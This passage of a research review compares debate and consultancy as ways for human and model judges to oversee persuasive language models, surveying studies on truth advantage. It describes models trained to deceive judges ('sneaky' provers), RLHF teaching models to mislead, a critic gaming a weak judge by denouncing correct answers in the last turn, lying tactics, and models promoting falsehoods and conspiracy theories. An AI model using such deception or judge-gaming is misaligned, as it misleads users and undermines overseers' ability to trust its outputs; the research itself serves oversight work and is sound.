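One of the stories, *The Cool War*, shows how a persuader can leave out information while appearing to cooperate. Michael and colleagues picked it because the contrast between debate and consultancy is very clear. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The true answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

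A human consultant defended the false answer with a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge was suspicious, so she asked what a dishonest persuader would say for the other side and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant complied, and even mentioned that the police later arrested the Cubans with a cache of arms, but he never explained that Pashkov had framed them. After 11 rounds the judge gave the false answer 60 per cent, saying that evidence might be hidden from her.

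Careful questioning sometimes led judges to the right answer. In another story, people became "changelings", with bodies altered to suit other planets. The judge had to decide whether they mainly did this to gain superhuman powers or to work efficiently and shorten prison sentences. She noticed gaps between the persuader's quotations and asked for the missing lines by their position in the text. One of those lines described a law that let convicts earn their freedom by working as changelings. She answered correctly, but only after many rounds, and the researchers say such successes were unusual.

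The participants discussed tactics between sessions, including tactics for lying. They suggested that a consultant asked for evidence for the other side could say that the story contains none. If the judge would find it suspicious that anyone had proposed an answer with no support, it might be better to seem helpful by giving her some harmless evidence.

### What an opponent adds

In the debate about *The Cool War*, the debater on the consultant's side made the same case with the same quotation. But the opponent quoted the scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and a later line in which the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The judge leaned toward the false answer at first, but after three rounds she gave the true answer a 99 per cent probability.

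The most obvious benefit of an opponent is that someone who has read the story now wants the judge to see the missing evidence, so the judge no longer has to guess what to ask for.

An opponent also helps the judge by leaving claims undisputed, because a claim that an informed opponent doesn't dispute is probably sound. The judge learns very little when a lone persuader's claim goes undisputed. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why human debaters left judges better informed than human consultants did, despite quoting slightly less per round. On average, a debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story and a consultancy 5.8 per cent.

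In a debate, the judge has to reject one of the two debaters, so a tendency to believe whoever is talking to her doesn't favour either side. The debate accuracies correspond to truth advantages of 68 points for human debaters, 56 for GPT-4 and 76 for GPT-4-Turbo.

These benefits depend on a competent opponent. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the person defending the truth had failed to use important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found that the truthful side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts in their debates. GPT-4 debaters barely engaged with each other, which may be why adding a second GPT-4 didn't help. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave them 1.6 for responding to their opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

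Judges can also lose the benefit of an opposing debater by stopping too early. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, she had stopped immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could challenge her new reasoning. Requiring one more round would easily prevent both habits.

### Newer studies

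Nobody seems to have repeated the hidden-passage consultancy experiments with human judges and a recent model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still cites the 2023 and 2024 experiments as evidence that judges do worse with a lone persuader. There is reason to expect different results now, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo were reluctant or clumsy when defending falsehoods, while GPT-5 never conceded in the later experiment by Jones and colleagues.

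In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates between language models about four detective stories. These judges hadn't read the stories and had to pick the culprit from two suspects. The wrong suspect was the innocent character whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty.

The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. Some versions were longer, while others used technical jargon, contained logical fallacies, or were designed to keep the judge's attention on information she had heard early on. The rewritten side was sometimes the one accusing the true culprit and sometimes the other. The researchers used only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the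 opposite direction.

The rewriting moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effects of the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. So rhetoric can move judges even when an opponent replies, though the error analyses might suggest otherwise. However, the analysis assumes the effect is the same for both sides, so it can't be used to tell whether the techniques help a false accusation more than a true one.

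Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each story used only one order, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but it could just as well have arisen because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier.

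The two figures average about 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing and far below the 84 and 88 per cent in the earlier debates. Judges in this experiment couldn't question the debaters, and most of them read a debate that the researchers had altered to mislead or distract. The wrong suspects were also chosen for their ability to fool readers. Any of these could explain the low accuracy, but the result still shows that an opponent and a hidden story don't guarantee a large truth advantage.

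*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a new consultancy result, though it did not use hidden passages. The study used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger persuader than GPT-4-Turbo, and its questions covered little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while with a single persuader it went from 51 to 49 per cent.

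If the persuader defended true and false statements equally often, 49 per cent corresponds to a truth advantage of about −2.5 points. Based on the percentages, probably only about 80 people judged a consultancy, so the confidence interval would run from roughly −24 to +19 points. Even +19 is well below the 48 to 61 points in the hidden-passage consultancies. The stronger persuader may explain the difference, but these judges also had prior beliefs to overcome, and there was no story from which a persuader could show them verified quotations.

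## Results with model judges and with stronger persuaders

Khan and colleagues also ran their experiments with language models as judges, and the truth advantage in consultancy almost disappeared. Model judges picked the true answer 48 per cent of the time with no persuader, 76 per cent in debate and 54 per cent in consultancy. An accuracy of 54 per cent means a truth advantage of 8 points, compared with 56 points when people judged the same persuader (GPT-4-Turbo) on the same 47 questions.

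A judge model that saw the whole story answered 92.5 per cent of questions correctly, so the models could read well enough, but they were poor at testing a one-sided case. More capable judge models did clearly better in debate but hardly any better in consultancy.

The truth advantage was small largely because the judge nearly always agreed with the consultants. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, note that GPT-4-Turbo sided with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. If it accepted 90 per cent of answers on average and the truth advantage was 8 points, it accepted about 94 per cent of true answers and 86 per cent of false ones. A judge with that average acceptance rate can have a truth advantage of at most 20 points.

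Signal detection analysis corrects for the model judge's stronger lean toward the persuader, and the model was still much worse than people at telling good arguments from bad. On these figures, its d′ was about 0.5, while the human judges' was at least 1.5. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments gave the truth a large advantage with one kind of judge and almost none with another, so a single figure can't describe the persuader independently of the judge.

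### Strengthening a persuader without an answer key

Khan and colleagues made persuaders more convincing without using the right answers, mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring model picks the most persuasive of N drafts. Like the judge, the scoring model has no access to the story. It compares each draft with a placeholder argument for the other answer and picks the draft it is most likely to side with.

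In the other method, critique and refinement, a second model writes several criticisms of a draft, the scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the persuader rewrites the draft. This helped less than best-of-N, perhaps because writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

To compare the results, the researchers held a tournament between 20 debaters, which they built from four language models with different amounts of sampling and refinement. Each debater played four matches, swapping answers with its opponent in each. The researchers then gave every debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of

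1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, with plain Claude 2.1 set at zero, so it should beat plain Claude about 69 per cent of the time.

The researchers use the correct answers only at the end, when they rate each debater as if it were two players, one that always defends the true answer and one that always defends the false one. The difference between the two ratings is the debater's truth advantage. It is measured on a log-odds scale, where each 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8.

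### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

All the debaters were more persuasive when arguing for true answers, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other on a separate set of 400 questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger models. This pattern held for three judge models. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, which would help whichever side the story supports.

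In consultancy, by contrast, persuaders gained more with false answers than with true ones as N increased, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made these models good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones. Picking the best of many drafts would then help false answers more, because it could find deceptive approaches that the models seldom used. Their scoring data from debates fit this account. The 16 drafts for a false answer differed much more in persuasiveness than the 16 for a true one, so discarding the weak drafts helped false answers more.

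However, some of the fall in accuracy follows arithmetically from consultants winning more often. If a consultant always wins, the judge accepts every answer, half of which are false, so her accuracy must be 50 per cent. (Khan and colleagues added this point to their data when they fitted the trend line.) A judge whose d′ stays at about 1 might accept 84 per cent of true answers and 50 per cent of false ones from a weak consultant, and 98 and 84 per cent from a strong one. Her accuracy would fall from 67 to 57 per cent, although she can tell true answers from false ones as well as before. Debate has no such limit, because the judge always rejects one side. The opposite trends therefore prove that judges accepted more of what stronger consultants argued, true or false, but not that these consultants were better at hiding the truth.

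GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off after best-of-16. This may not be a real limit, because the researchers sampled more randomly for best-of-32, which may have produced worse drafts.

In debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same as rounds were added, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell markedly after the second round. In consultancy, extra rounds raised accuracy. Judges accepted fewer false answers as the conversation went on, but also fewer true ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree.

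Taking a majority vote among several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't correct a judge that favors the persuader every time.

Kenton and colleagues tested how far these findings extend beyond science-fiction stories. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main persuader, debate beat consultancy on all nine question sets. All five persuaders in their ratings experiment did better when arguing for true answers, but this advantage grew only slightly with persuader skill on hidden-text questions and showed no clear trend on the rest. Best-of-4 sampling didn't noticeably change judge accuracy. The growth of the truth advantage in debate may therefore depend partly on using stories with a quote checker.

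In their error analysis, the judge had made a logical mistake of its own in 11 of 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case.

### When the persuader picks its own answer

The usual experiment assigns the consultant an answer to defend, but a model giving advice normally defends the answer it thinks is right. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. Gemini's answer was correct for 88 per cent of hidden-text questions, 84 per cent of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 per cent of questions with images. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong.

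The truth advantage here appears to be zero, but the wrong choices probably came from harder questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the correct ones. The persuader was also defending the answer it would have given anyway, so equal persuasion can occur when a model is simply mistaken. Equal persuasion is still a problem for training, because rewarding a model for convincing this judge would reinforce its errors as much as its correct answers.

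### How a judge's biases can imitate equal persuasion

Khan and colleagues found several faults in model judges that can shrink the truth advantage whatever the persuader does. Each needs a different check.

The judges favoured longer arguments, and ratings rose with length in a tournament where debaters wrote about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. A persuader can write 300 words for a false answer as easily as for a true one, so a consultant who writes more will get more answers of both kinds accepted. The lean toward the persuader then rises, and the truth advantage shrinks as both acceptance rates approach 100 per cent. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by rejecting debate arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

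Judges also favoured answers because of their position in the list. If the order is random, this bias doesn't favour true or false answers overall, but it shrinks the measured truth advantage. If a judge goes by position in 30 per cent of cases and by the arguments in the rest, a truth advantage of 40 points will be measured as 28. Khan and colleagues showed each debate twice with the answers swapped, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while being more than 98 per cent confident both times. Kenton and colleagues found that random ordering gives the same average accuracy as running both orders. But random ordering doesn't correct the shrinkage, so an experimenter still has to count how often swapping the answers changes the verdict.

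Overconfidence affects the results when the experimenter measures probabilities. Suppose the evidence justifies 80 per cent confidence in a typical true answer and 60 per cent in a typical false one. If a judge reports 98 per cent for both, the true answer's 20-point advantage disappears, even though the judge still chooses the same answers. Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident in every format, and its confident verdicts in consultancy were not especially accurate.

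A judge may also simply tend to agree with the consultant. In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, even before they trained the consultant to persuade. They fixed this by training the judge on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, which also made its stated probabilities more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists consultancy among the set-ups that can induce automation bias, or excessive deference to a machine's advice, which would have the same effect.

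### Training persuaders with and without an opponent

Training is a more serious test than best-of-N because it can teach a model new ways to persuade, while best-of-N only selects among responses the model would already write.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt that trained versions of Claude 2 on hidden-passage questions. Two persuaders each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The training rewarded the winner according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer and penalised the loser by the same amount. Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. Persuaders gained about 100 Elo points, according to slides from the *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023).

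A judge that saw no arguments was already right 67 per cent of the time, which means much of the apparent truth advantage came from clues in the questions or from prior knowledge. Still, the arguments' contribution to accuracy grew from about 6 percentage points to about 11. The judge's training may explain this increase better than the persuaders' training, because Radhakrishnan found no strong link between a persuader's skill and judge accuracy.

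Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed and trained only the persuader, Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate earlier debates. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and was trained to favor the one that left the judge more confident in that side's answer. One version learned by debating a copy of itself, and the other as a lone consultant. Neither version's rewards depended on which answer was right.

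Judge accuracy in debate rose by 4 points, a small but clear gain on 433 test questions. The trained debater also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant became more persuasive, and its average acceptance rate rose from 36 to 50 per cent, but judge accuracy in consultancy didn't improve.

Arnesen and colleagues report 68 per cent accuracy for consultancy as a whole. If accuracy stayed at that level throughout training, the judge accepted about 54 per cent of true answers and 18 per cent of false ones before training, and about 68 and 32 per cent afterwards. Both rates rose by 14 points, so the consultant's gain in persuasiveness did not depend on whether its answer was true.

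The consultant's methods are consistent with this. It seems to have quoted less after training, though that result was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its success with the training judge also did not predict its success with another model, GPT-4o, well (a correlation of 0.51, against 0.98 for debaters), which suggests that it had learned some of the training judge's weaknesses.

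Arnesen and colleagues also tested what it is about debate that helps. The table gives their average results over the course of training.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 36 points |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% | 44 points |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% | 50 points |
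| A debate in which each side can reply | 77% | 54 points |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge a case for both answers, and little came from rebuttal. Someone worried about a lone persuader could therefore get much of the benefit of debate by asking the same model to argue for the other answer too. Rebuttal might matter more with more capable debaters.

### Helpful and "sneaky" persuaders

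In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to deceive a smaller judge model, so that the judge could learn to resist it. The tasks were grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, the judge first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The persuader then practised two roles, earning rewards for convincing solutions that were correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. Its solutions went into the judge's training data for the next round.

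In the main experiment, a round ended once the sneaky solutions scored as highly on average as the helpful role's correct ones. The attacker's target was thus equal persuasion, and the training needed to reach it measured how robust the judge was. Kirchner and colleagues found that attackers needed more training in later rounds. They also trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role. After the first round, none of these succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a judge with a hundredth of the persuader's computing power. A judge with a thousandth of the persuader's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

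This makes the truth advantage look less fixed. A determined persuader can often eliminate it, but training the judge on examples of deception makes this harder. That training requires questions with known answers, though, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on easy maths.

They also tried rewarding the persuader only for convincing the judge, which is close to training on approval. With many of the judges, the persuader eventually produced solutions that the judge liked but were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time.

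People with limited time to check the solutions got better at judging the helpful ones over the rounds and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The decline on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The same pattern would appear if people had become more willing to accept any solution, provided the helpful solutions were mostly right and the sneaky ones mostly wrong. So these results don't establish that the truth advantage grew for human judges.

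### Does training on human approval have the same effect?

Many companies train models on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer and could consult the passage, while those judging programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

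For the story questions, the researchers tried rewards from two models, one of people's judgments on the same task and one of what chatbot users prefer in general. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a hurried human check.

| Training | Outputs people approved | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
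| Story questions, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. For programs, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, and people accepted correct ones about as often as before. The truth advantage would then have fallen by roughly 18 points. Wen and colleagues report that the story model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own tests despite being faulty.

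These figures would be strong evidence that approval training erodes the truth advantage, but they may not be sound. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they argue made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post about the re-examination, Wen defends the set-up as realistic.

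Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems. The re-examination undermines the reported size of the effect and the claim that standard training produced it here. The consultancy results of Arnesen and colleagues are now better evidence of how optimising for approval affects a persuader, although their judge was a model trained to imitate people.

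### Small models and persuasive falsehoods

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave a judge two short answers to a TruthfulQA question. One was a neutral explanation of the truth and the other a forceful defence of a common falsehood, such as the claim that sharks can't get cancer. Each of the five open models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, wrote both answers and judged them.

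Their measure divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all verdicts, so confident mistakes count for more. Most models did best by this measure when the answers were about 90 to 120 words long. Several were misled more often by ordinary questions than by those designed to trick models.

Agarwal and Khanna's study shows that a small model can persuade a copy of itself to accept a false answer, but it can't show that truth has no advantage. The forceful speaker always defended the false answer, so the study can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of truth. The judge may have been responding to the forceful tone, or it may have favored the misconception before reading either argument.

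### Results with newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the full consultancy comparison with the leading models of late 2026 as both persuader and judge. The newer experiments cover parts of the question, often with smaller or older models.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when a lone persuader defended the right answer and much less accurate when it defended the wrong one, even though the judges could draw on prior knowledge of the topics. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o was still sensitive to which side spoke first.

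*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* is the most informative recent work on training. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution to a competition maths problem and another criticised it, while a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether the solution was right. The proposals became more accurate during training, and improved more than when the proposer was trained without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh and emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution was correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

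As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to persuade the judge to reject right answers, even with an opponent defending them. The researchers attribute this to the rules, which reward the critic only for getting solutions rejected and give it the last word. A stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, showed the same trend more slowly. Each method was trained only once, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

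*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. This helps them as judges only if they resist false answers more than true ones. Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't correct weaker AI models' mistaken beliefs the way it corrected people's.

A judge may be misled even without a skilled persuader. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' judgments about as much, on average, as a deliberate attempt to persuade them.

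## Results when people can draw on their own knowledge

Unlike judges of hidden-passage questions, people who ask a chatbot about physics, vaccines or the news usually know something about the subject already, which may help them notice flaws in an argument for a false answer. But they may also hold a false belief that makes them resist the true answer. Results from experiments under these conditions seem contradictory, ranging from a clear advantage for truth to a slight advantage for falsehood.

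### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues published the most direct recent test in November 2026. Participants answered two-choice reasoning questions (30 in the first three experiments and 24 in the fourth) and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5 and the participants were 671 undergraduates. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant.

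In the pooled conversations where the advisor's record could not distort the result, the models persuaded 81 per cent of judges who initially disagreed with them when arguing for true answers, and 71 per cent when arguing for false ones. These averages combine very different results from first conversations, which were about questions the judges felt sure of, and final ones, which in two experiments were about the questions they felt least sure of.

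| Conversations with a language model | Number | Average initial confidence | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 290 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| Final | 387 | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Both | 677 | 65% | 81% | 71% |

A statistical model fitted to these conversations puts the truth advantage at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 per cent confident in their first answer and 17 points for people who were 90 per cent confident, on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). Nearly all of the difference comes from people who started out right. The AI models talked roughly 82 per cent of them out of the right answer when their confidence was 50 per cent, but only 60 per cent when it was 90 per cent. People who started out wrong gave way almost as often at 90 per cent confidence (77 per cent) as at 50 per cent (83 per cent).

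Someone who is sure of a right answer often knows why it is right and can check the persuader's argument against that reason, which someone who is sure of a wrong answer is less able to do. But participants gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong, so only about 12 per cent of initial answers were both confident and right. Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but those who liked to think hard about things were somewhat harder.

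The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. In the final conversations, people succeeded 65 per cent of the time with true answers and 33 per cent with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time. The truth advantage was 32 points for people and 15 for GPT-5, but this 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). I roughly calculate its standard error as 11 points, so the real difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 40 points. Part of people's larger truth advantage also reflects how badly they argued for false answers they had themselves rejected. It is much clearer that GPT-5 was more persuasive overall, as it won judges over to false answers about as often as people won them over to true ones.

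The models made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations where they defended a false answer and in 7 per cent of those where they defended a true one. But the only tactic in a model's opening message that predicted success was flattery, which a model can use whether its answer is true or false. Flattery wasn't assigned at random, so the models may have flattered judges who already seemed receptive. GPT-5 used flattery in 8 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40 per cent of comparable ones, so flattery can't be the main source of GPT-5's success.

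### What the arguments add to a bare answer

The third experiment included a bare-answer control. The table shows how often judges who had disagreed with the answer switched to it in the four introductory rounds. It covers only participants who never learned which answers were right.

| What the judge received | True answers | False answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 points |
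| A bare answer | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| Difference | 56 points | 16 points | 40 points |

Arguing for an answer, rather than only stating it, added 56 points when the answer was true and 16 when it was false. Bare answers showed no advantage for the truth. They should have shown one if the truth had an advantage only because true answers sound more plausible, or because people who know the right answer never change their minds. This suggests that the advantage arises when people discuss the reasons.

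Each advisor in these rounds was either always right or always wrong, so the 40-point difference may partly reflect the advisor's record. The evidence on this is mixed. In the final conversation, every advisor defended a false answer, and those that had always been right did no better than those that had always been wrong (38 and 48 per cent), so a good record doesn't seem to have made people trust an advisor more. But in the first conversation, before there was any record, the models succeeded almost as often with false answers (59 per cent) as with true ones (65 per cent). The gap then grew over the next three rounds, as it would if a record did matter. In the second experiment, the gap was already large in the first conversation (88 against 54 per cent) and didn't grow afterwards.

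The participants in the third experiment who did get feedback provide a cleaner estimate, because they too had seen no record before their first conversation. In that round, conversations succeeded 74 per cent of the time for true answers and 61 per cent for false ones, while bare answers succeeded 32 and 29 per cent of the time. Arguing therefore added 42 points for true answers and 32 for false ones, a difference of 10 points. Each figure is probably based on about 25 people, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 18 points, which is compatible with both no difference and the full 40 points. In both estimates, the models' arguments made false answers considerably more persuasive than bare answers were.

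### Advisors that are always wrong

Participants resisted some false answers, but they didn't grow suspicious of the model that kept offering them unless someone told them the right answers. The table shows how often the model won the final conversation after being right in all four earlier rounds or wrong in all four.

| Experiment | After being always right | After being always wrong |
|---|---|---|
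| First: unsure judges, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Second: unsure judges, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third: confident judges, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third: confident judges, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When participants in the second experiment rated how often the advisor said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-wrong model 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. Yet they followed the always-wrong model's advice just as readily. Even in the first experiment, where feedback exposed every error, participants couldn't tell whether the advisor was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely.

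A truth advantage within single conversations therefore may not protect people over time. They may reject some of a bad advisor's false answers and still trust the next answer as much as before. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which argued either for or against the theory. Participants knew they were talking to an AI assistant, but those who heard the case for the theory learned only afterwards that it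 might have misled them.

In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.7 points when it argued in favour. The difference between the two effects was not significant. Based on the published confidence intervals, the 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from about half a point in favour of debunking to 3.6 points in favour of the conspiracy. The study therefore passes an equivalence test if differences under 4 points are considered too small to matter. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results in the second study, with a drop of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9.

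The averages don't show that arguing for a theory more often produced small changes in belief, while arguing against one more often produced very large changes. In the first study, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of the participants who heard the case against and 8 per cent of those who heard the case for. Belief started at about 55 on average, so more people had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. Someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. This could explain the difference, although true arguments might also be better at changing minds completely.

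Participants also rated the AI more highly when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), found it more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. Their opinion of an argument was therefore a poor guide to whether it was leading them toward the truth. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have felt challenged when the AI attacked a theory they had found partly credible, and affirmed when it supported the theory.

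In the third study, the researchers added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.8. About half of this gap arose because the model argued against the theory in roughly 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. In the conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, the gap was 3.2 points (p = 0.038). The paper reports that promotion was 67 per cent less effective in these conversations than in the second study, but its other figures imply a rise in belief of about 8 points, which is only a third less.

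The instruction worked partly by removing falsehoods. Another AI system with web search rated the accuracy of every factual claim from 0 to 100. In the second study, the average was 89 for conversations against the theory and 77 for those in favour. With the new instruction, the averages were 91 and 90. A persuader that made almost only accurate claims could therefore still move people toward a conspiracy theory, presumably by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. Omission was also the main cause of error on hidden-passage questions.

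The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims from the first one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, to below where it had started. The researchers didn't try to reverse the other group's beliefs in the same way, so the studies can't show that false beliefs are easier to reverse than true ones. They also measured belief only immediately after the correction.

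### Claims about Covid-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 Americans judged claims about Covid-19, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines were ineffective. GPT-4o argued in both debate and consultancy, and could cite web pages, including unreliable ones, for either side. The researchers also tested claims about the climate, but only with language models as judges.

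Judges' accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy and rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage slightly, because the researchers ran the debates second, with 51 of the same judges, chosen partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged in the consultancies.

The consultant moved many judges in both directions, although the net drop was only 1.4 points. The paper reports the consultancy results separately for true and false assigned answers and for judges who initially agreed or disagreed, which is enough to calculate the acceptance rates.

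| Judges | Accepted a true answer | Accepted a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Began by agreeing with the consultant | 90% | 81% |
| Began by disagreeing | 75% | 51% |
| All, after the consultancy | 84% | 63% |
| All, before the consultancy | 62% | 39% |

The consultant raised acceptance by about 22 points for true answers and 23 points for false ones, so by this measure it was about equally persuasive for both. But among judges who initially disagreed with it, the consultant persuaded 75 per cent when it was right and 51 per cent when it was wrong, a truth advantage of 24 points. The two measures differ because most judges started with the right answer, as they did in the quiz by Liu and colleagues.

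In consultancy, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 59 to 64. When the consultant contradicted a right answer, 61 per cent of the mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39 per cent of the sceptics. Each group had only 34 people, so this difference needs replication. The sceptics may have been warier of official-sounding sources, and this may have helped them against a consultant that was wrong half the time.

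### Honest and deceptive explanations

In the oldest of these experiments, 128 people judged 14 news headlines before and after reading a short explanation by GPT-3, a model from 2020 (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest*). They couldn't reply to the explanation. Honest explanations argued for the correct verdict on the headline, and deceptive ones argued for the incorrect verdict. The accuracy scores below reflect how close people's ratings were to the truth.

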